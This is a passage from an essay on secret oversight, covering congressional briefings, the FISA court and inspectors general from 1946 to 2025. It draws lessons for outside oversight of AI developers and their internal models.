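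If this is right, a weak overseer could be worse than none, because people who know that nobody is checking may insist that someone should. *Torturing the Rule of Law*, in The National Interest, describes how even honest overseers can spread an error. When an agency misleads them, their findings rest on falsehoods, and citizens then vote based on those findings. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, treats congressional oversight as a series of actions that serve as both symbol and signal. Secret oversight could keep its symbolic value even after it stops conveying much information.

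Sagar points out in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that governments can use secrecy to justify controversial policies as well as to hide wrongdoing. An official can always say that critics would agree if they knew what he knows, and the claim sounds more convincing when a legislator from the other party has seen the same information.

It is doubtful that the public would take a secret overseer's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, because people may put little trust in such an overseer. Many distrusted the FISA court after Snowden's disclosures, though it took that leak to make them so sceptical.

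Defenders of secret oversight can answer that a lack of visible action may mean it is working. McCubbins describes a "law of anticipated reactions," under which officials avoid conduct that would lead Congress to cut their programmes or end their careers. If the threat works, Congress rarely has to carry it out, so outsiders see little happening. A well-informed insider can also get a problem fixed by speaking privately to the agency's head. Confidentiality may help, because an organisation can back down more easily when the dispute isn't public.

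Evidence suggests that scrutiny changes behaviour. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, although scholars have often overlooked this effect. *Drive and Wave* examines the Los Angeles police after a corruption scandal. When accountability to the public rose in 1998, arrests per crime fell by 40%, and they returned to their earlier level after accountability fell in late 2002. Officers called their response "drive and wave." The scrutiny may have deterred some useful police work.

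*Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which also uses the Los Angeles police as its example, describes a choice between internal monitors, who tend to be biased against the people the agency serves, and external ones, who make officials worry too much about being investigated. An evaluator embedded in an AI developer might likewise come to share their colleagues' outlook, while an outside investigator might make the developer's staff reluctant to try anything new.

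These studies support the defenders only in part. Congress conducts much of its oversight in public, and the Los Angeles reforms made the police more accountable to the public, so publicity may partly explain the results. Deterrence also depends on a credible threat. An overseer who has no substitute for Congress's power over agency budgets, and who can neither punish a developer nor speak publicly, can only try to persuade it.

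### What silence is worth: an illustration

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the meaning of silence depends on the overseer. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious problem before anyone reviews it, and set it at 0.2. Let *s* be the chance that a real problem leads to a visible warning, and assume that the overseer never gives a false warning. If the public hears nothing, the chance that the model has a serious problem is:

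*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the chance that there was a problem but no warning. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there was no problem.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have serious problems. A weak overseer with *s* = 0.15 warns the public about 30 of them. It says nothing about the other 170 or the 800 sound models, so 17.5% of the 970 models without a warning have problems. That is barely better than the public's starting estimate of 20%. A strong overseer with *s* = 0.9 warns about 180 and misses 20, so only 2.4% of the 820 models without a warning have problems.

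If the public mistakes the weak overseer for the strong one, it will underestimate the risk by about 15 percentage points, putting it at 2.4% when the true figure is 17.5%.

Suppose the defenders are right, and the overseer with only 30 public warnings also gets another 150 models fixed quietly. Then 20 of the 970 silent cases still have problems, about 2.1%, which is slightly better than the strong overseer's result. But the public still sees 30 warnings and 970 silences, so it can't tell by counting warnings whether an overseer quietly fixes problems or misses them. Deterrence would help by reducing *p* instead. If fear of review halved the number of models with problems to 100, the weak overseer would leave 85 problem models among 985 silent cases, or 8.6%.

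Theory cannot establish which of these numbers is closest to the truth. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe a similar impasse among scholars of Congress, some of whom assume that expert officials systematically mislead legislators while others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Researchers could estimate part of *s* by planting known flaws in models and counting how many an overseer finds, but they would also need to know how often a finding leads to a public warning. To measure quiet correction, they would need private records of what the overseer asked for and what the developer changed.

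The historical record is a biased substitute for such measurements because failures often become public through leaks and scandals, while successful corrections may stay classified. Sagar warns in *Who Holds the Balance?* that a government can obstruct later judgment by refusing to declassify the relevant secrets, and that partisanship can distort that judgment even when the facts come out.

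## Case histories of American legislators cleared to see secrets

Since 1946, Congress has let selected members see some of the government's most secret programmes. In the six cases below, confidential briefings never exposed or ended the main problem without outside help, usually from a newspaper, a leaker or a campaign group. Cleared legislators did much better when they had a large staff, the agency's own documents and a way to publish what they found.

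### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear programme, and a congressional committee to oversee it. The committee had a rough precedent in the war, when four committee chairmen secretly approved money for the atomic bomb and officials hid the funds in other agencies' budgets. The new committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and the commission had to keep them "fully and currently informed." The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* cites scholars who considered the committee perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress.

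Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew a great deal. The committee averaged about 20 staff, while the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow experts from the agency it oversaw. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the United States had or where the military kept them. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

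The committee could also act on what it knew. It handled nearly all legislation on atomic energy. From 1951 the commission had to lay certain decisions before it for 30 days, which gave Congress time to block them. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of veto unconstitutional in 1983. When Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman in the 1950s, withheld information because he was also a confidential adviser to the president, Senator Clinton Anderson led a bitter campaign against him. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the committee agreed to confirm his successor only after receiving assurances that the new chairman shared its view of how to run the agency.

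The committee used this power mostly to get more nuclear technology. Observers credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission." The committee urged a cautious commission to expand its programmes and defended the commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear-propulsion programme, had within the committee. Another member, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

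Oversight was weak because the committee and the commission wanted the same thing, not because of the usual causes, ignorance and lack of power. In the theory of delegation, an agent that shares its principal's aims needs little monitoring. But the committee was itself an agent of the public, and part of the public came to want something else.

That disagreement was slow to surface because few other members of Congress knew much about atomic energy and the committee guarded its information closely. Senator Mike Mansfield regarded the arrangement as a model for overseeing the CIA. He argued that the public had confidence in the atomic programme because it knew that "trusted Members of both Houses" were following it, according to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a note from 1953 or 1954 opposing his plan. The agency replied that the Armed Services Committees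 could inspire the same confidence. It also complained that members of the Joint Committee were the source of that morning's headlines about the hydrogen bomb. Mansfield presented legitimation, in the form of public confidence, as a benefit of oversight, and the CIA disputed only the need for a new committee to provide it.

Confidence in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy declined in the 1970s. By the early part of the decade, groups worried about reactor safety were objecting that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and some of the committee's members had begun to share their concerns. Congress replaced the commission with two agencies in 1974. Two years later, the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Congress abolished the committee in August 1977.

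In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called intelligence oversight "dysfunctional" and suggested the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as one model for reform. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the intelligence committees already had the same legal right to information, so that right cannot have been the main source of the Joint Committee's strength. Its staff, its control over legislation and its members' unity mattered more. A joint committee on AI would need similar strengths, and it too could become a promoter of the technology it oversees if its members came to regard American leadership in AI as their mission.

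### The Church Committee, 1975–76

Oversight of the intelligence agencies was much looser in those years. A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees heard about the CIA's work informally, and some preferred not to hear too much. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said in 1956 that he was reluctant to seek information he would rather not have.

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. A month later, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a select committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The committee interviewed about 800 people and went through 110,000 documents in 15 months. It described CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and an FBI campaign to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. It also found that for three decades the NSA had obtained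 copies of telegrams entering and leaving the country. The NSA stopped collecting them in May 1975, during the investigation.

The Church Committee had a large staff of lawyers and researchers, the power to issue subpoenas and strong public support. It also decided for itself what to publish. President Gerald Ford asked it to keep its report on assassination plots secret, but it published the report after agreeing to leave out some names.

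As a result, Ford banned political assassination by executive order in February 1976, and the Senate established its permanent intelligence committee that May. The House established its own in 1977, and in 1978 Congress passed the law that created the FISA court.

The Church inquiry is the best evidence that cleared legislators can uncover serious abuses. But they began looking only after a newspaper report alerted them, and many of the abuses were already over. The political scientist Loch Johnson, an aide to Church during the inquiry, has since described a recurring pattern in which a scandal provokes a burst of scrutiny that gradually fades.

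### Iran-Contra, 1984–86

The permanent committees soon faced an administration willing to lie to them. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan's staff ran two secret operations without telling Congress. One armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The other sold missiles to Iran to try to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon.

Congress at first restrained the Nicaraguan operation by prohibiting aid meant to overthrow the government in fiscal 1983 and limiting all aid to $24 million in fiscal 1984. After the public learned that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbours without adequately notifying Congress, legislators cut off all military funding in October 1984. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that the president, his national security adviser and the staff of the National Security Council, a White House advisory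 body, then secretly raised $34 million from other countries. Private donors gave another $2.7 million. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North ran the supply operation through a private network with its own aircraft and Swiss bank accounts.

In the summer of 1985, newspapers reported that National Security Council staff were helping the contras. The intelligence committees asked about this, and national security adviser Robert McFarlane assured congressional committees, in person and in writing, that the staff were obeying the law. His successor, John Poindexter, repeated the assurances a year later, and Oliver North, a member of the council staff, told the House Intelligence Committee that he was neither raising money for the contras nor giving them military advice. North later admitted that he had taken part in making false statements to Congress.

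In his finding of January 17, 1986, on arms sales to Iran, Reagan cited "extreme sensitivity and security risks" and directed the head of the CIA not to report the finding to Congress until he said otherwise. The Los Angeles Times printed it in *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (1987). The law at the time required notice "in a timely fashion" but set no deadline. Reagan had signed an earlier finding in December 1985 to cover a shipment that had already taken place. Poindexter destroyed that finding because, he testified, disclosure would have embarrassed the president politically.

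Secrecy hid the contra operation from Congress more effectively than from America's adversaries. North testified that the Soviet, Cuban and Nicaraguan press knew about it. The investigating committees concluded that the staff's real fear was an outcry at home. Their majority report, excerpted in the Los Angeles Times (1987), said the officials saw other people in government as a threat if they knew what was happening.

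Accidents and the press exposed both operations. On October 5, 1986, a supply plane came down over Nicaragua, and a captured American crewman soon said he had been working for the CIA. A month later, a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran, as the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022) recounts. A Justice Department official then found a memorandum showing that North had sent profits from the Iranian sales to the contras.

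The investigating committees believed that if the intelligence committees had known about the arms sales to Iran, they would probably have objected, as the secretaries of state and defense had. That is plausible, but Reagan might have continued the sales anyway, since he had already overruled both secretaries.

To prevent a repetition, the majority recommended written findings, notice to Congress within 48 hours, an audit staff for the intelligence committees and an independent inspector general at the CIA. Congress created that post in 1989 and wrote new rules on findings into law in 1991. Eight Republicans, including Dick Cheney, the senior House member among them, dissented from the majority report. They argued that officials had made mistakes of judgment but had shown no systematic disrespect for the law.

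### Warrantless surveillance, 2001–07

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without a warrant. The programme targeted people with suspected links to al-Qaeda. In October 2001, officials briefed the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The NSA gave about 17 briefings to members of Congress and their staff before the New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005.

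Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003 and received his first briefing on July 17. He wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. According to CBS News, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities." He blamed the security restrictions and his inability to consult staff or counsel. He planned to keep a copy of the letter in secure storage, according to UPI (2005). James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a passage from his book *State of War* quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

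After Rockefeller released the letter, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he was "puzzled" by it, The Washington Times (2005) reported. Roberts argued that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive and that feigning helplessness isn't one of them. He had a point, since the letter raised concerns without asking Cheney to stop anything. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, later told investigators that no legislator at the briefings had suggested ending the programme.

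But most of a senator's powers depend on telling other people what he knows. Rockefeller could not ask the rest of his committee to hold hearings or restrict funds for a programme its members did not know about. He also could not ask a lawyer whether it was legal, which was the most important question. The same restriction caused trouble inside the executive branch. For about a year and a half, only one lawyer in the Justice Department office that advises on legality had access to the programme. When other lawyers read his analysis, they found what they considered serious flaws, and several senior officials came close to resigning in March 2004 before Bush agreed to changes. Those lawyers had the expertise and the documents that Rockefeller lacked.

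JURIST's *Democrats say they never approved NSA domestic spying program* (2005) reported that Bush cited the briefings to defend the programme after it became public. Rockefeller replied that nobody had given the briefed members a chance to "either approve or disapprove" it, according to a copy of his statement on Progress Pond, a political blog. Both accounts can be true, because briefing legislators is not the same as asking for their consent.

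Exposure did not immediately lead to an investigation. In March 2006 the Senate committee rejected Rockefeller's proposal for a thorough review, and he complained in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today* (2006) that his Republican colleagues preferred "to operate in the dark." In May the White House agreed to brief both full committees, which he welcomed in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Administration's Decision* (2006). The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that in January 2007, just after Democrats took control of Congress, the White House said it would no longer allow such interceptions without court approval.

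### CIA detention and interrogation, 2002–14

The CIA also briefed few legislators about the harsh interrogation methods it began using in secret prisons. One method was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face to make him feel he is drowning. In August 2002, CIA interrogators waterboarded a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, at least 83 times. The agency briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees on its methods the following month.

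Legislators briefed on the CIA's interrogation methods still disagree about what they were told. Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said officials told her that waterboarding was legal but not in use. Porter Goss, the Republican chairman, said he had understood that the CIA would use the methods described. In 2009 the CIA released a list of its briefings. Senator Bob Graham checked it against the detailed notebooks he kept of his daily activities and said that three of the four briefings listed for him had never happened. Briefing a few people orally may leave no reliable record to settle later disputes about what an overseer learned.

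Some legislators pushed back. Graham asked the CIA for more information in 2002. The Senate committee's later study found that the agency did not provide it, and that CIA officials privately noted he would soon leave the committee. In February 2003 Representative Jane Harman, Pelosi's successor on the House committee, asked the CIA's general counsel whether the White House had approved the methods as a matter of policy. She also urged the agency not to destroy its interrogation videotapes, but it destroyed them in November 2005.

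That same month, the Washington Post revealed the secret prisons. The CIA did not brief the full Senate committee on its methods until September 6, 2006, just before Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. With more members informed, Congress passed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, but Bush vetoed it in March 2008. President Barack Obama ended the programme when he took office.

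The Senate committee's staff then examined more than six million pages of CIA records, which the committee had been unable to do during the programme, and wrote a study of about 6,700 pages. The summary, published in December 2014, concluded that the methods had not been effective for obtaining intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed important findings and objected that the staff had not interviewed the officials involved. The lack of interviews was a weakness in a study of what those officials knew and intended. Even so, the staff could use the records to compare what the CIA had told Congress with what its officers had written at the time, which nobody could do at a briefing.

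The CIA had supplied the computers on which the committee's staff read the records. In January 2014 agency employees searched the staff's section of the network to find out how they had obtained an internal CIA review. John Brennan, the CIA's director, initially dismissed allegations of spying on the Senate, but apologised after the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. An embedded evaluator working on an AI company's systems would face a similar danger, since the company might be able to see which records the evaluator opened and read the evaluator's draft conclusions.

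### Bulk collection of phone records, 2006–15

Far more legislators could learn about the NSA's collection of phone records. Under secret orders from the FISA court, the agency gathered records of Americans' calls in bulk, including the numbers dialled and the length of each call but not what anyone said. The intelligence and judiciary committees knew about the programme. Before Congress renewed the underlying law in 2011, the Justice Department also supplied a classified explanation for all members. The House Intelligence Committee did not circulate it to the rest of the House, though it offered briefings.

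Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, believed the government was relying on an interpretation of the law that the public would reject, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining it. In May 2011 he told the Senate how Americans would react when they learned of the interpretation: "they will be stunned and they will be angry." His warning was accurate but too vague for most people to act on.

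At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct his answer afterwards. Other committee members also had reason to know the answer was wrong, but none corrected it in public.

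Less than three months later, the Guardian published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Clapper apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of a different programme. In 2015, an appeals court ruled against the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and Congress then ended it.

Secrecy only partly explains the cleared members' silence. The leaders of both intelligence committees had supported the programme, and they defended it after the leak. They thought it was lawful and useful, but most legislators and voters had not had a chance to decide whether they agreed.

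### When cleared members changed an operation

Wyden had more success with a similar programme that collected records of Americans' emails. He and Senator Mark Udall spent much of 2011 asking the intelligence agencies for evidence that it worked, and the government shut it down that year. The senators said the agencies could not provide that evidence, while officials said the programme was closed for operational and resource reasons. Wyden and Udall could not describe their role until July 2013, after one of Snowden's leaks revealed the programme.

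Nancy Pelosi appears to have changed a covert operation in 2004, when she was the House Democratic leader. Time magazine reported that she objected strongly to a plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's coming election and that the administration scaled it back. Seymour Hersh reported in the New Yorker the next year that officials had gone ahead by other means, which the White House denied. If Time was right, even a single legislator can influence a covert operation through a restricted briefing.

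Congress also cut off money for a CIA operation in Angola, over Ford's objections. The Senate voted for the cut-off in December 1975, the House agreed in late January, and it became law in February 1976. Classified briefings had alarmed some senators, but the press had also reported on the operation, so the cut-off was only partly a result of secret oversight.

Timing may explain some of the difference between Pelosi's experience and Rockefeller's. She objected to a plan before the election it was meant to influence, whereas he objected to surveillance that had been running for nearly two years. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service attributes much of the Joint Committee's influence to its insistence on getting information while decisions were still pending. This suggests that overseers would have more influence if they were told about an internal AI model before staff started relying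 on it than if they received a quarterly summary of its use.

### What the public record leaves out

| Case | Who was told, and how fully | What cleared members did | What exposed or changed the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946–77 | Joint committee of 18, with extensive access | Shaped policy and promoted nuclear technology | Safety campaigners and other members of Congress |
| Church Committee, 1975–76 | Select committee with a large staff and agency documents | Investigated, published and proposed reforms | Newspaper report, then the committee's own findings |
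| Iran-Contra, 1984–86 | Intelligence committees not notified, then misled | Restricted contra funding; asked questions and received false answers | Downed plane and a Lebanese magazine |
| Warrantless surveillance, 2001–07 | A few leaders, mostly without expert help | Rockefeller wrote a private letter | Dispute among government lawyers; newspaper report; change in control of Congress |
| CIA interrogation, 2002–14 | Committee leaders at first; full Senate committee in 2006 | Asked for information; later investigated and published | Newspaper reports; new president |
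| Phone records, 2006–15 | Intelligence and judiciary committees; other members unevenly | Most leaders supported it; Wyden hinted at it publicly | Snowden's leak, followed by court and congressional action |

These cases probably make secret oversight look worse than it is, because most of them entered the public record as scandals. Successes can easily stay hidden. In the case of the email programme, the public would not have heard of the senators' efforts without an unrelated leak.

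Congressional oversight may deter schemes without leaving a record, even in classified files. Robert Gates, who led the CIA in the early 1990s, wrote in his memoir that some "awfully crazy schemes" might have been approved if officials had not expected hard questions from Congress. His testimony carries some weight because he had spent years facing those questions. But he did not list the schemes, and nobody can check how many there were.

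The record also omits failures that remain secret. Iran-Contra might have lasted much longer if the supply plane had not been shot down. Other programmes may have misled their overseers just as badly and never been exposed.

The six cases were chosen because they are famous and well documented, so they cannot show how often cleared legislators catch problems. They are better evidence of how secret oversight fails. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many programmes the legislators reviewed, how many objections they raised, how the agencies responded, and which programmes had serious problems that the legislators missed.

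## What court opinions and inspectors' reports reveal

Court opinions and inspectors' reports give a less selective view of secret oversight than famous scandals do, because they record routine approvals as well as crises. By 2012 the public had seen only six opinions from the FISA court and the court that hears its appeals. The government released many more after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and the total had reached 88 by early 2021. In these opinions, judges took violations seriously and sometimes imposed tough remedies, but they usually learned of a violation only when the government told them, often years after it began.

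### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal district judges, who take turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time. In most cases, only the government appears. When the FBI wants to tap someone's communications, an agent swears to the facts in a written application, and the judge decides based on those facts. *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, an order the court issued in December 2019, notes that the agency applying is the one with the relevant information and the means to get more. A judge can ask questions but has no investigators to check the answers.

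Judges also approve ordinary criminal wiretaps after hearing only the government's side, but a defendant can challenge the wiretap later. Most targets of foreign-intelligence surveillance never find out about it. In 2025 the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain information from such surveillance, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

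In letters to Congress, Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described its procedure. The government normally submits a draft application at least a week in advance. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews it, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge then tells the government, through the staff, what the decision is likely to be. The government can add facts, accept new conditions, ask for a hearing or drop the application.

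### Why the approval rate is ambiguous

The Department of Justice reported that in 2013 the court did not fully or partly deny any of the 1,588 applications that included electronic surveillance. Figures like this led critics to call the court a rubber stamp. Walton replied that the department counted only final applications, after the government had changed or withdrawn the weak ones. He reported that between July and September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. He admitted that it could be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it.

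Since 2015, the law has required the courts to publish their own figures, which include drafts that the government abandoned after learning that a judge would refuse them. For 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches and said the court had modified the proposed orders in eight. The courts counted 257 applications, of which judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three entirely. Judges therefore changed or refused 39% of applications by the courts' count, but about 3% by the department's.

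Even the courts' figures are hard to interpret. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, a modification may mean that the judge shortened the surveillance or added a reporting requirement, neither of which implies a weak case. A high approval rate may mean that government lawyers know what the judges will accept and prepare their applications accordingly. Walton pointed out that judges had authorised all but five of 13,593 ordinary criminal wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012.

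The court sometimes refuses applications outright. In January 2025, ODNI reports, it rejected an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities the government wanted to monitor. The judge could find that flaw by comparing the application with the law. False statements of fact are much harder to find this way, and the approval figures don't show how many the judges missed.

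### The phone-records orders of 2009

In May 2006 the court first allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Under its order, analysts could search the records only with a phone number or similar identifier that they had good reason to link to particular terrorist groups. The legal standard was "reasonable, articulable suspicion."

The NSA did not keep to the standard. Every day it compared incoming phone records with an "alert list" of identifiers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. By January 2009 the list had 17,835 identifiers, but only 1,935, about 11%, met the standard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), which Walton signed on March 2, concluded that the safeguards had been violated so often that this critical part of the system had "never functioned effectively."

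The court learned of this from the Department of Justice. According to the department's *Memorandum of US* (2009), department lawyers discussed the alert list with NSA officials at a briefing on January 9, 2009, and notified the court six days later. By then, the practice had continued for more than two and a half years, even though each renewal application had to include a report on how the NSA was following the rules.

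Those reports were wrong from the start. In August 2006 the NSA told the court that it put foreign numbers on the list only after establishing that they met the standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted the description had asked colleagues to make sure it was "absolutely true," but nobody corrected it, and later reports repeated the mistake. The agency said no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. It also said some staff thought the restrictions applied only to data in its archive, but Walton said this interpretation "strains credulity."

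An AI company could make the same kind of mistake. Its safety staff might sincerely describe how an internal model works with other systems without knowing that engineers on another team had connected it differently. An overseer who read only their description would repeat the error. Accurate reporting depends on the company understanding its own systems, and the NSA's experience shows that overseers can't safely assume it does.

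The NSA's first fixes did not work either. Thirty-one analysts had searched the phone records in April 2008 with 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard, without realising that they were using the restricted database. The agency retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to choose to enter the database. But between December 2008 and January 2009, two analysts searched it with another 280 unchecked identifiers.

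In January Walton ordered the government to identify every official who had known about the misuse of the list. In March he barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's permission in each case, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. He also required the agency to report on a full review of its systems and show that it had tested its fixes. But he let it keep collecting the records because the government had repeatedly said that the programme was vital to national security.

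The court restored the NSA's power to approve its own searches in September 2009, but in November Walton found that the agency's new reports were not detailed enough, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online collection of court cases. His response shows that a secret court can impose serious restrictions without a public scandal. The delay shows the court's main weakness. Walton acknowledged it in a 2013 statement, quoted in The Japan Times' *Secret court's effectiveness dependent on U.S. government being honest, top judge admits* (2013), saying that the court could not investigate noncompliance and had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it.

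### A third misstatement in under three years

After the phone-records disclosure, the court ordered the government to check the similar programme that Wyden and Udall later challenged, which collected internet data such as email records. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says this order prompted the government's first reports of problems. An NSA review then found that the agency had been exceeding the court's limits since 2004. Virtually every record included some data that the court had not authorised.

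The government disclosed another problem on May 2, 2011, in a letter to the court about "upstream" collection, in which the NSA intercepts internet traffic as it travels through the network. The law allows the agency to use this method to target foreigners abroad. The court had understood that the NSA collected individual messages to, from or about its targets. The government wrote that the agency sometimes collected bundles of messages and kept the whole bundle if any part mentioned a target. Some bundles contained messages between Americans who had nothing to do with the target.

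Judge John Bates wrote in a footnote to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011 that he was troubled that the government had, for the third time in less than three years, disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. The earlier two concerned phone records and internet data.

Bates's opinion also shows how much an overseer can learn once it knows what to ask. In response to his concerns, the NSA manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 items from the more than 13 million it had collected upstream in six months. The sample included 5,081 bundles, ten of which contained at least one message sent entirely within the United States. From this, the NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year.

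The agency had not looked for domestic messages among the items that contained only one message, which made up about 90% of the sample. When the court asked about them, the NSA said that the proportion of domestic messages should be no higher than in the bundles, but it gave no estimate. The court worked out an upper figure for itself:

- Ten domestic cases among 5,081 bundles is a rate of 0.197%.
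- About 11.9 million of the items collected in six months contained a single message.
- Applying the same rate to them gives about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year.

The single messages could therefore have added far more domestic communications than the bundles the NSA had counted. Bates approved most of what the government wanted but found that its rules for handling the bundles violated the surveillance law and the Constitution. The government revised the rules, and the court approved them in November. Upstream collection had continued throughout the review, as the law allowed.

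The revised rules barred analysts from searching the upstream data for information about particular Americans. In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been breaking this rule. The judge who reviewed the matter criticised the delay in disclosing this as an institutional "lack of candor", according to ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor*, an article on an advocacy site. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice that had caused much of the trouble. The court's persistence helped to end the practice, but this took nearly six years from when the court first learned of the problem.

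### Inspectors who could read the files

An inspector general does not have to accept an agency's account of its own conduct. The Justice Department's inspector general can interview the FBI agents who prepared a surveillance application and compare it with their records. This made a great difference in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

Between October 2016 and June 2017, four FISA court judges each approved surveillance of Page as a suspected Russian agent. The inspector general's review, published in December 2019, found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications. For example, the FBI did not tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had given it information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was not a CIA source, and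 later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two of the four applications to surveil Page had lacked sufficient evidence. The inspector general found no evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to open its investigation, but he did not accept the explanations he received for the errors in the applications. His staff had examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people, while the judges had seen only the applications. He began his review in March 2018, when the surveillance was already a political controversy.

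In March 2020, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described the mistakes as relevant to whether there had been probable cause to believe Page was a Russian agent. It barred FBI and Justice Department staff under disciplinary or criminal investigation over their surveillance applications from working on new ones. In its Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019 (2020), the department had promised to tell the court promptly about any material error it found. That was an improvement, but the court still relied on the department to find the errors.

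The inspector general also checked whether the problems went beyond Page. In March 2020 he reported on 29 applications from eight FBI field offices to monitor Americans. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file with a document supporting each factual claim in an application. The FBI could not find the file for four of the applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported facts, averaging about 20 per application.

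These findings suggest that errors were common in applications that had attracted no public attention. They do not show that the surveillance was unjustified, because an error might be a misspelled name, a wrong date or a true fact that was poorly documented. The Justice Department and FBI eventually told the court that they had found 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. They were assessing their own work, so they may have been too lenient. The test also could not catch evidence that agents had left out of an application, and such omissions were among the most serious failures in the Page case.

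In 2021 the inspector general added that at least 183 of the files required for more than 7,000 applications over about five years were missing or incomplete. Few judges would have had reason to suspect this, because an application looks the same whether or not its file exists.

Regular checks of this kind would be useful for internal AI models. An overseer could choose a few claims from a company's risk report, such as a claim that staff review everything a model does on sensitive systems, and ask to see the logs. The company would not know in advance which claims would be checked. Even a small sample would test whether the company's reports were reliable and give staff a reason to keep records that supported them.

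### What a second body found about the phone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent federal agency whose members have clearance to examine counterterrorism programmes. After Snowden's leaks, it investigated whether the NSA's phone-records collection was legal and whether it worked, two questions the court had never fully answered.

The court had authorised the collection 33 times before it wrote an opinion, on August 29, 2013, explaining why it was legal. emptywheel's *When Judge Reggie Walton Disappeared the FBI Director* (2014), a post on a national-security blog, cites the board's report as confirmation of this. The leak had already made the programme public when the court wrote the opinion.

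In January 2014, the board concluded by three votes to two that the law did not authorise the programme. The law allowed the FBI to obtain records relevant to an authorised investigation. The majority argued that the phone records had no connection to any specific investigation when the government collected them, and that almost everyone's calls could not be "relevant" merely because some might prove useful later. They also noted that the law gave this power to the FBI, but the NSA was receiving the records. The dissenting members thought the government's interpretation, which many judges had accepted, was reasonable. The federal appeals court that ruled against the programme in 2015 agreed with the majority that the law did not authorise it.

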